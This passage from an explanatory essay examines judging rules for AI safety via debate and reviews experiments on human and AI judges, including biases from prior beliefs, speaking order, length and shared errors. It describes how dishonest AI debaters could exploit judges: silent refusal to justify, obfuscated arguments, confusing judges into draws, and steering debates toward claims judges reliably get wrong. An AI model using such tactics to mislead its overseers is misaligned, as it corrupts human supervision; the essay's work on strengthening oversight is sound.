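Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. The debater who answers first has a good record by then, so the judge may mistake its false statement about 8 and 5 for a harmless slip.

Demski compares this with school debating, where the issues are familiar and a speech rarely changes the judge's mind. Judges who voted for the side they agreed with would rarely reward a good speech. He allows that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but says he would want to see an argument for that.

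Vanessa Kosoy thought that judges should give their honest opinion anyway. Developers can teach a beginner system in other ways than by wins and losses. They could first train it on debates between people, or let it observe people until it can predict what they will do, including how they will judge. Either method would help early in training, but neither stops a judge from trusting a good debater too much. Her proposal to assign the sides in advance helps with that.

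Kosoy also questioned whether debate needs arguments that are too long for the judge to read. An AI system would be very useful if it quickly found answers that a person could fully understand but might never have found. In debates about such answers, the judge can eventually see the whole argument, so voting for the likelier answer should work much better. Demski felt better about this version of debate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about questions like the list, where the judge can check only a small part of the argument.

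Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, expected any successful rule to end up close to honest voting. If debate works, the better answer wins, and a judge who knows this will believe the winner. But he didn't offer this as a reason to think debate works.

### The last word and the silent debater

If unanswered claims stand, Bob has a reason to split the list, because his sums for the two halves count until Alice refutes them. But Alice can refute them too easily. Bob says the total is 44 because the halves sum to 23 and 21. Alice says on the last turn that the second half really sums to 23. Bob can't reply, so her refutation stands and she wins. Demski calls this a terrible rule, because it basically rewards whoever gets the last word.

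Debaters who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible claim for the last turn, or use the turn before it to make a claim that takes two turns to refute. Demski suggests ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny. But if that chance is one in five, Alice's false refutation still wins one time in five.

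In competitive debating, a team also has to answer everything, because it loses marks for any opposing argument it leaves unanswered. Irving and colleagues want one demonstrated flaw to win the debate, however many arguments the opponent gave, so that the debate can stay on a single line of argument. They worry that judges may find this strange. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the emotionally convincing one.

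Losing over one flaw is also harsh on a debater whose argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, since the argument can be good even if one piece is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They say this needs testing, because people often struggle to judge arguments about probabilities.

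Ruling against the first debater to say something false seems to solve the problem of the last word, because the judge has to be convinced that a statement is false. Demski liked this rule at first, since debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer. Then he noticed that a debater could win by refusing to justify anything.

In his example, the first debater says that the numbers on a list add up to 92. The second says 91, and explains that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie, but won't say which half is wrong or give its own sums. The judge can't add up half the list, so neither debater is caught in a falsehood. The judge therefore votes for the more likely answer, which is the first debater's because the debater who answers first is usually right. Explaining its answer didn't help the second debater and gave it more chances to be caught.

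Rohin Shah replied that the game can and probably should be symmetric, so that the judge has no reason to trust one debater more. This weakens the silent debater, who might still win about half the time if the judge has to guess. The rules that Barnes and colleagues used go further by requiring both debaters to support their positions with smaller claims and letting each attack the other's.

### Counting the time left

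Christiano's rule gives debaters a reason to explain themselves even if nothing forces them to. With no time left, the judge can check the sum of only two numbers. If there is time to split a list once, a debater can prove the sum of four numbers, since the opponent has to say which pair's sum is wrong and the judge can add that pair. Two splits are enough for eight numbers and three for sixteen.

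Suppose Bob says that the total is 44 because its halves add up to 23 and 21, and there is time for one more split. Alice insists on 46 but gives no reasons. If she doesn't challenge either half, the judge assumes that Bob could have defended both, adds 23 and 21, and sides with him. If she challenges the 21, they debate only that half. Bob splits it into 8 and 13, Alice disputes the 13, and the judge checks it by adding 8 and 5. Bob wins the whole debate because the judge decides it on this narrower dispute alone.

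A debater also gains less from having the last word. If Alice makes a claim when no time is left, the judge should accept it only if it's self-evident. Christiano says "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer at this point than "definitely X". He applied the same reasoning when Demski worried that debaters would use circular arguments too large for the judge to notice. He replied that the judge will be very uncertain about the last claim in such an argument, and so about every claim that depends on it.

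The judge can't always assume that an unchallenged claim is defensible. The assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious mistakes. Even late in training, Christiano says, we know only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. A debater with an obfuscated argument relies on the judge to assume that its unchallenged claims are defensible, because its opponent can't find the flaw.

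Two conflicting answers may also both be defensible in the time left. If there are 32 numbers and only two splits left, neither debater can prove a total. Christiano says that what a judge should infer from two defensible answers is "basically the open research question". In practice, he and his colleagues told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. The winner was then usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to prove in the time available.

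Demski found the rule unclear because it seemed to cover only debates in which nobody challenged anything. Christiano referred him to the fuller rules in *Writeup*, which cleared up some of Demski's confusion, and said that imprecision wasn't the main obstacle at the time. Some imprecision is reasonable for a small team that can talk to its judges, but a developer who hires thousands of judges will need clearer instructions.

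It's also unclear what the judge should infer when a debater concedes an objection. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume they would probably have accepted the objection after hearing it debated. The team was fairly sure this was wrong, because debaters also concede for tactical reasons.

For example, suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises a weak objection that the judge would reject 80% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the whole debate depends on the objection, so its chance of winning falls to 80%. If it concedes and still has an 85% chance of winning with the objection added to its argument, it should concede. The judge would then assume that the objection was probably valid, although it probably wasn't. (The 80% and 85% are invented.)

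### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. They thought it would be much easier for a judge to look for evidence of a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two arguments.

The rule works well on the list. Once the judge finds that 8 and 5 make 13, not 15, Alice can't be the perfectly honest debater, so Bob must be, and the answer is 44.

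The judge can also confirm this from what the debaters agreed on. Both accepted that the first half adds up to 23 and that 6 + 2 = 8, and 23 + 8 + 13 = 44. A judge voting for the more likely answer sees the same numbers but can't use them, because that judge has no reason to trust either debater.

A judge who treats agreed claims as true can even settle a dispute about ideas they don't understand. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the "free functor" between two structures is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the agreed claims imply it is unique, and rule against her.

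Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but is flawed, and the opponent might miss it. The debaters may also honestly agree on something false, and so mislead the judge, because they are copies of one model and share its mistakes.

The full rules in *Writeup* make a slightly different assumption, telling judges that exactly one player is trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. This was accurate in the team's experiments because one debater had to defend a worse answer. If both debaters chose their own answers, both might be honest, but the rules would still lead the judge to assume that one was lying.

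In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski says that this rule requires strange behaviour from the judge, who has to accept claims about huge calculations until someone disproves them. He would rather have the judge assess each claim on its merits, without assuming that the debaters could justify it. The judge would then do most of the checking of the answer, and the opponent would mainly expose manipulative arguments. This is safer when the debaters are unreliable, but it gives up much of what debate can do in theory. The judge could recover some of it by starting new debates about smaller questions.

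### What a caught falsehood proves

A debater can have the right answer and still be caught making a false claim. Suppose Alice now claims the correct total of 44, but says that the halves make 21 and 23 when they really make 23 and 21. Bob, who claims 46, attacks the second half, and Alice splits it into 8 and 15. The judge adds the two numbers that make up her 15, which are 8 and 5, and gets 13. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, or if the judge assumes that one debater is perfectly honest, Bob wins with the wrong answer.

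A fully trained Alice wouldn't do this, because she could have given the right sums. But debaters that are still learning will often make such mistakes, so the judge has to decide how much it can infer about a debater from catching it in a falsehood.

Suppose that one debater is honest and the other is dishonest, and the judge starts with no idea which is which. Judges catch a falsehood from honest debaters with probability *h* and from dishonest ones with probability *d*, and catching one debater doesn't affect the chance of catching the other. In this debate, only A gets caught. This can happen in two ways:

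- A is honest but slipped, and B is dishonest but got away with it. This has probability *h*(1 − *d*).
- A is dishonest and got caught, and B is honest and made no mistake that anyone caught. This has probability *d*(1 − *h*).

The probability that A is the honest debater is therefore

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *h*)].

All the rates in this table are invented. The last column also assumes that exactly one answer is right and that the honest debater has it 90% of the time.

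| Honest debaters caught | Dishonest debaters caught | Chance that A is honest | Chance that A's answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% | 7% | 16% |
| 30% | 40% | 39% | 41% |

If honest debaters never make mistakes, one falsehood proves that A is dishonest. If they rarely make mistakes, it's still strong evidence. But if judges catch honest debaters almost as often as dishonest ones, it's very weak evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often judges catch dishonest debaters than honest ones, not just on how often they catch dishonest ones.

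As the last column shows, the judge has to infer from the falsehood whether the debater is honest, and then from the debater's honesty whether its answer is true. The second inference can be weak, especially when an experimenter has assigned the sides.

A judge using this calculation should also consider the kind of falsehood. A wrong date is probably a slip, while an invented test result probably isn't. The two kinds have different values of *h* and *d*, so the judge shouldn't count them equally.

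### Why a false assumption can be right for training

Barnes and colleagues argue that debaters can be trained using this assumption even though it is often false. As in the toy debate, honesty is the best strategy against an honest opponent if it beats every kind of dishonesty more than half the time. How the judge decides between two liars doesn't affect this, so the assumption can give silly verdicts in those debates without changing the best strategy.

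For example, suppose an honest debater beats an occasional liar 60% of the time and a constant liar 80% of the time (these figures are also invented). Honesty is then the best strategy against an honest opponent, no matter how often the occasional liar beats the constant liar.

But a system in training doesn't start with the best strategy, and it usually improves in small steps. Suppose both debaters lie constantly, and the judge picks between any two liars at random. A debater who became completely honest would win 80% of the time, but one who merely lied less would still win only 50%, so training would not reward small steps toward honesty.

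Barnes and colleagues worry that their rule might reward complete honesty over dishonesty without reliably rewarding a debater for being less dishonest. This could make it hard to learn an honest strategy that wins.

One commenter on *Writeup* thought the rule would often reward small improvements anyway, because the debater who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of catching Alice in a lie each round and a 10% chance of catching Bob, and the debate continues until at least one is caught. Alice gets caught first 73% of the time, Bob gets caught first 19% of the time, and both get caught in the same round 8% of the time. Alice would therefore win more often if she lied less.

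The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat irrelevant lies. If judges punish every small error, debaters may spend their time hunting for errors that don't matter. But if judges ignore irrelevant errors, a debater who gets caught can argue that the point was irrelevant.

Another option is to judge each step separately. Irving and colleagues describe a version in which a new pair of debaters speaks at every step, and the judge decides which member of each pair did better. They proposed it so that no debater would have a reason to defend an earlier debater's lie, but it would also let the judge reward a debate that was only partly honest. However, the judge has to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate, which may be as hard as judging single moves in Go is for a novice.

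### When both debaters mislead or both answers are wrong

If the judge catches both debaters lying, the judge should drop the assumption that one of them is perfectly honest for that debate. That also means no longer assuming that claims they agree on are true, because two dishonest debaters may agree on something false that neither would gain by exposing.

In the calculation above, the probability of catching both debaters in a falsehood is *h* × *d* whichever one is honest, so a judge who catches both is back at 50%. The judge can still compare how serious the falsehoods were, but a better way to find the right answer is to set aside both debaters' unsupported claims and look at the checked evidence.

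In the dispute about the town's well, the true side lied about the earlier tests and the false side left out the April result. A judge whose verdict will train the debaters might want to penalise both, but in a zero-sum game penalising one debater rewards the other. The judge would have to decide whose behaviour was worse, which has nothing to do with whether the water is safe.

Both answers can also be wrong. Suppose Alice says that the list adds up to 46 and Bob says 45. Bob shows that Alice was wrong about the sum of 8 and 5, so he wins under the rule that the first falsehood loses. The judge has learned that Alice's argument is wrong, but has no reason to believe that the total is 45.

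For their final question, Barnes and colleagues asked judges whether the claim together with the objection was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. If Alice claims that the total is 46 and Bob objects that 8 and 5 make only 13, this wording lets the judge accept Bob's objection without accepting his total.

The judge can also rate each answer separately. Kosoy proposed that the judge estimate the probability that each debater's answer is correct, *p*₁ for the first debater and *p*₂ for the second. The first debater would then score *p*₁ − *p*₂, and the second *p*₂ − *p*₁. If the judge gives 10% to the first debater, Alice, and 5% to the second, Bob, Alice scores only 0.05. If the two probabilities had to add up to 100%, the same judge would give Alice 67%, and she would score 0.33 for an answer that is probably wrong.

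Sometimes neither answer is right because the question is vague. One commenter on *Writeup* gave the example of whether viruses are alive. People made progress on this by understanding what viruses do, and no longer needed to classify them as alive or not alive. A judge can declare such a debate a tie. But if the question is whether to take action A or action B, someone still has to choose, even if "right" is as vague as "alive".

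Barnes and colleagues had similar trouble with their physics questions. While preparing the case for a wrong answer, they sometimes found that the question left out a detail and that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable. They tried to fix these questions before using them. A judge who notices the same problem during a debate should say what the answer depends on instead of trying to decide which debater is lying.

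### When to say "I don't know"

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. Irving and colleagues think judges should reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Without that condition, debaters could answer "I don't know" to everything.

In the paper's vacation example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. Bob can defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali, unless Alaska has an offsetting advantage that the judge can't compare with it. If he can't defeat it, Alice's admission of ignorance should win.

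They also give the example of a board game. The debaters have 100 moves to show which player can win, and Alice says that this isn't enough. Alice and Bob then play from that position, with Alice trying to delay her defeat and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question can be settled in time; otherwise, Alice has shown that it can't. She can't make her case just by pointing out that a very long game is possible, because Bob may be able to avoid it. In Go, for example, professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed games that last more than 10⁴⁷.

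The same test works for a list of 32 numbers with two splits left. Alice can point out that the judge would need four splits to check a total, so neither debater can prove a total in time.

Irving and colleagues admit that developers can only partly check whether a judge accepts "I don't know" as an answer too easily or not easily enough. Everyone will notice if debaters say it so often that debate becomes useless, but a confident answer to a question that nobody could really settle is much harder to notice. The researchers regard honest ignorance as an acceptable failure, while a successful lie could be disastrous.

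In an assigned debate, neither debater may argue that the answer is unknown, so the judge must decide alone whether to call a draw. The simplest rule is to score a draw as zero for each side, but this gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a false side with a 10% chance of winning has an expected score of −0.8. Causing enough confusion to get a draw would raise that to 0. Barnes and colleagues list this among the strategies they were worried about. Penalising both debaters for a draw isn't a good solution, since it could discourage the true side from raising a flaw that is hard to explain.

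An undecided judge should therefore ask why. If the debaters have argued clearly and the evidence doesn't settle the question, a draw is fair. If one debater has dodged every question, the judge can count that against it, at least for training. Dodging doesn't make the other debater's answer true, so someone who needs the answer may still have to accept "I don't know".

The judge should also distinguish not knowing what happens from not knowing why it happens. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team avoided such questions after that because it wanted to test explanations. But a judge who had seen a genuine video could have answered confidently without understanding the physics.

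### Questions for the judge, in order

A judge whose only job is to train the debaters may do best to assume that one of them is honest and to rule against whoever gets caught. Someone who needs the answer can't stop there, and could ask these questions in order:

1. What would make each answer true, and could both be wrong? For the well, the answer depends on what is in the water now, so the latest test matters most.
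2. What can I check, and does it settle the question? If the April report is available, the judge should read it before deciding whom to trust.
3. Which claims did a debater leave unchallenged, even though it had the knowledge, the time and a good reason to challenge them? The true side said that the April test found too much lead. If the false side had seen the report and had a turn left, its silence about April suggests that this is true.
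4. If I remove every statement that turned out to be false, does either case still stand? The true side lied about January, February and March, but the April result alone is enough to make the water unsafe.
5. If I'm still undecided, how much should the falsehoods I caught lower my trust in each debater? This depends on how often honest debaters make the same kind of mistake. If both debaters lied, the judge shouldn't rely on a claim merely because they agree on it.
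6. Is what remains enough to choose an answer? If nobody can produce the April report and the judge has no good reason to believe either account of it, the verdict should be "I don't know", along with a request for a new test.

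## Errors that judges bring to the debate

A judge can follow the verdict rule exactly and still choose the wrong answer because of what they believed beforehand, which debater they read first, or how the arguments were written. Developers who train on these verdicts also train on the judge's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human judge as fast becoming the weak link in supervision, partly because people make errors under time pressure.

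### What the judge believed beforehand

A prior belief isn't an error in itself. If nearly all the wells in an area are safe, a judge should want strong evidence before deciding that one of them isn't. If that well is in fact unsafe but the debate provides only weak evidence of it, the judge can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

A judge's prior belief leads to error when it changes how they weigh the evidence, for instance if they check only the claims they dislike. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments that found this confirmation bias in professional judges as well as jurors.

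Experimenters can't tell from a verdict alone how much a judge's prior beliefs influenced it, so they ask judges for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. It also makes sense to hide the first answer from the debaters, since models often lean toward arguing for whatever they predict the judge will like.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues used true-or-false claims about COVID-19, a subject many people had firm opinions about. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds using reference sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, the judge had a single copy as a consultant.

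| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Consultancy: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% (232 sessions) | 63.4%, 55.9% (227 sessions) |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% (216 sessions) | 59.3%, 64.3% (221 sessions) |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% (448 sessions) | 61.4%, 60.0% (448 sessions) |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while for sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics, perhaps because sceptics are slower to trust a lone adviser.

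Holding the mainstream view also helped judges little at the start, when the two groups were only about three points apart across all sessions. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks work and has to assess the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The claim is true but sounds like an argument against masks.

They also tried AI judges. Models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% with debate, compared with 69.8% for models without these instructions and 70.1% for the human judges. We can't tell from these final scores how much the debate contributed, because the models may already have known many of the answers.

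### Unfamiliar topics

Each participant in the COVID-19 study judged several debates, so one debate could affect how they judged the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 paper, accepted at the NeurIPS conference, by showing each participant only one debate. They also chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions.

The study used ten scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of specific statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. A total of 507 people judged the debates, some alone and some in groups.

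Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. Next they chose between two specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and gave up. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the false one. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, participants chose again.

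| Condition | Judges (right + wrong general belief) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 (47 + 45) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 (48 + 32) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 (41 + 48) | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In the first condition, 19 judges changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4 changed from the right answer to a wrong one. This improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). With a consultant, 16 judges changed to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one.

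These results don't show that debate beat consultancy. One change can be statistically significant and another not, even if the two hardly differ, so comparing debate with consultancy requires its own test. Carro and colleagues don't report one for these human judges, but their counts are enough for a rough calculation. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, and after consultancy, 39 of 80 were. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24, so it could be due to chance.

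Debate looks better when we compare how much judges improved, but this comparison favors debate because its judges happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. Its lead was 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. The COVID-19 study had many more sessions and is better evidence that debate works better than a consultant who is wrong half the time.

Most of the improvement came from people whose general belief was wrong. They went from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with the right general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. So the people who most needed correcting still did worse than a coin toss after the debate. (Neither group's change is significant on its own.)

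Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because judges who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the same one. The evidence for this is weak. The judges who answered a different question scored 58.4%, which isn't clearly better than guessing, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points.

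The results for AI judges were mixed. When the experimenters didn't assign them a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models either hardly changed or improved by too little to rule out chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate seemed to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. These shifts are small, but the same pattern appeared when they used the model in panels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved with either belief.

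The judges may have been following instructions more than showing prejudice. Carro and colleagues prompted them to take the assigned belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model could find these instructions contradictory.

### Speaking order

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective mystery and said who was guilty. 63% of judges were right when the true side spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second.

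The difference is large, but speaking order may not be the only cause. The experiment used four mysteries, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions. The true side went first in two and second in the other two, so the figures compare different mysteries as well as different orders. The result would look the same if the culprits in one of these pairs were easier to identify.

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of argument order more cleanly by showing AI judges the same debates in both orders. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no clear effect of order.

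The position that judges favour varies between experiments. In these debates both sides wrote at the same time, and the small models favoured the argument they read first. In the earlier experiments where debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could reply to the first. Writing at the same time removes the advantage of replying, but the judge still has to read one side first.

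Experimenters often run each debate in both orders so that the order doesn't favor either side overall. This doesn't make the verdicts any better, since a judge who always picks the first argument will still be right exactly half the time. It is more informative to compare the two verdicts on each debate and treat the judge as undecided if they differ. With human judges this takes two people, because a person's first reading would influence their second.

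### Length and style

Liu and colleagues also changed how one side argued, without changing the evidence in the story. They tried four kinds of changes, one of which made the argument longer, and applied each to the true side in some debates and the false side in others. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose argument was changed, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an evenly balanced debate, that would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%.

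Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. None of the four alterations had a significant effect by itself, so we can't say which of them matter. The average effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and none away from it.

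An effect like this helps the true side as often as the false side if both write in the same way. But it lets a debater win for reasons unrelated to its answer, and a debater trained on the verdicts could learn to exploit this.

The usual precaution is a word limit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that limits of up to 150 words kept training stable but can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A word limit also doesn't address other differences in style.

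Warning judges about bias might help. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed bias on either side. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But some participants may have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it.

Directing judges toward particular kinds of evidence may also help. Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though they may simply have been more careful readers. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, but they haven't tested this.

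A debate can't help a judge who never changes their mind, so we shouldn't try to make judges immune to persuasion. Oisin Suttle, a law professor at Maynooth University, told Legal Futures that the arguments put to AI models substantially shape their legal conclusions (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). This is a fault only if bad arguments persuade the models about as easily as good ones.

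### Text from a similar model

An AI judge might prefer arguments that resemble its own writing. If both debaters are copies of the same model, as in the experiments by Rahman et al. and Carro et al., this preference should help both sides about equally. The preference matters more when different models debate, and experimenters can then have the models swap sides or use judges from several developers.

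Mistakes that the judge shares with the debater are harder to deal with, because the judge is unlikely to notice them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examines an extreme case, in which developers train a model on its own verdicts without a reference answer. This assumes that the model's verdicts track whether answers are correct, and Zhou argues that they don't.

Debates give only indirect evidence that judges prefer familiar text. Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same developer as the Claude Opus 4.5 debaters, lost accuracy, while GPT-5.2 gained. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from other developers, also didn't gain when they had no assigned belief. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them. They note that Kenton and colleagues also found that debate could reduce accuracy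 when the judge was the same model as the debaters. To separate a preference for familiar text from these other explanations, an experiment would have to vary the source of the text while keeping the arguments and the judge's ability the same.

### Using confidence as a filter

Some verdicts are more reliable than others, so a developer could use only those the judge is confident about. Carro and colleagues tried this on roughly 220 human verdicts given straight after a debate, with confidence measured from 0 to 100. Of all the verdicts, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75.

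At a threshold of 85, accuracy rose only slightly further, to 75.0%, and 27.6% of the verdicts remained (about 60, of which 45 were right). The paper doesn't give the share kept at a threshold of 75, but it must be at least 27.6%. The discarded verdicts were still right about 56% of the time, so the filter throws away some useful information. The filter may also keep mostly the easier questions, in which case 75% would be too optimistic for the hard ones.

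A confidence threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without making them more accurate, so many more of their wrong answers would pass the threshold. AI judges assigned a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a threshold would have kept the wrong answers and removed many of the right ones.

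Rahman and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges did clearly better with debate than with consultancy, but only slightly better than if they had said 50% every time.

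### Panels and voting

Another option is to ask several judges. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore helps when judges are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong.

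After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three whose members had all read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, they went from 45.8% to 65.3%. That was the highest final accuracy of any method for human judges, but only two groups better than the simple majority.

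Most of that rise came from the debate, not from voting. After the debate, about 59% of the individual judges in the experiments that supplied the groups were right. If such judges make independent mistakes, the formula predicts that a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

Human judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate in groups, but they were more confident. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

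AI judges were right less often when they were forced to agree. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the opposite. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels after the debate, but 44.0% of panels were right after the judges had to reach a consensus, a drop of 19 panels. However, Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed (about 16) as wrong, so much of the drop may come from this rule rather than from judges talking each other into errors.

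Judges were under pressure to conform. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Even without that requirement, 25.1% of minority judges changed theirs, compared with 8.2% of majority judges.

A panel's diversity mattered more than its size. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed several models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any method tested. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear whether the models or the profiles helped. They didn't test voting in mixed panels.

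### Errors that every judge shares

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues present their panels as a first test of this argument.

A judge who is 99% accurate on average can still be unsafe to rely on, most clearly when debaters narrow a large dispute to one claim. Suppose the debate could end on any of 1,000 claims, and the judge would reliably get 10 of them wrong. If the final claim were picked at random, the judge would err 1% of the time. But if the false side can influence where the debate ends, it may win by steering the debate to any one of those 10.

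Suppose three judges each get an unrelated set of 10 claims wrong. The majority will be wrong only on claims that at least two of them get wrong, which on average is about 0.3 claims out of 1,000. If all three get the same 10 claims wrong, the majority will be wrong on all 10, as a single judge would be.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't look for claims that the judges would get wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their results show how judges do on average, not in the worst case.

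Real AI judges also share many of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from five models and tested how well they judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. A jury whose members shared fewer mistakes might do better, but to choose one, a developer would need to know in advance which judge will be wrong about which answer.

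## Testing whether the debate makes the judge more accurate

A judge with blind spots may still do better with a debate than without one. To find out, experimenters hold debates about questions whose answers they already know, and count how often the judge is right:

1. Choose questions with one clearly correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.
2. Check that the debaters know more than the judge. Find out how well the judge does with no help, and how well it does with everything the debaters can see. These scores are the floor and the ceiling.
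3. Give each debater the true side equally often, and vary which side the judge reads first.
4. Use the same questions for the judge alone, for consultancy and for debate. Each human judge should see a question only once, because people remember the answer. Consultancy and debate should give the judge the same amount to read.
5. Record each verdict and how confident the judge was.

For the first step, Khan and colleagues kept only reading questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. The second step shows how much room there is for improvement. If a judge scores 50% alone and 90% with the full text, a debate that brings the score to 80% closes three quarters of the gap. If the judge already scores 85% alone, debate can improve the score by almost nothing.

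The judge can also score well because the debater on the false side concedes. Khan and colleagues found that AI models often did this when assigned a wrong answer. If they always did, the judge would be right every time, but the method would be useless on questions the models can't answer themselves. The researchers therefore recommend improving debaters' win rate across both sides rather than the judge's accuracy. They also recommend giving both sides the same instructions.

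Experiments can also measure the judge's calibration, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. One common measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping verdicts by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences.

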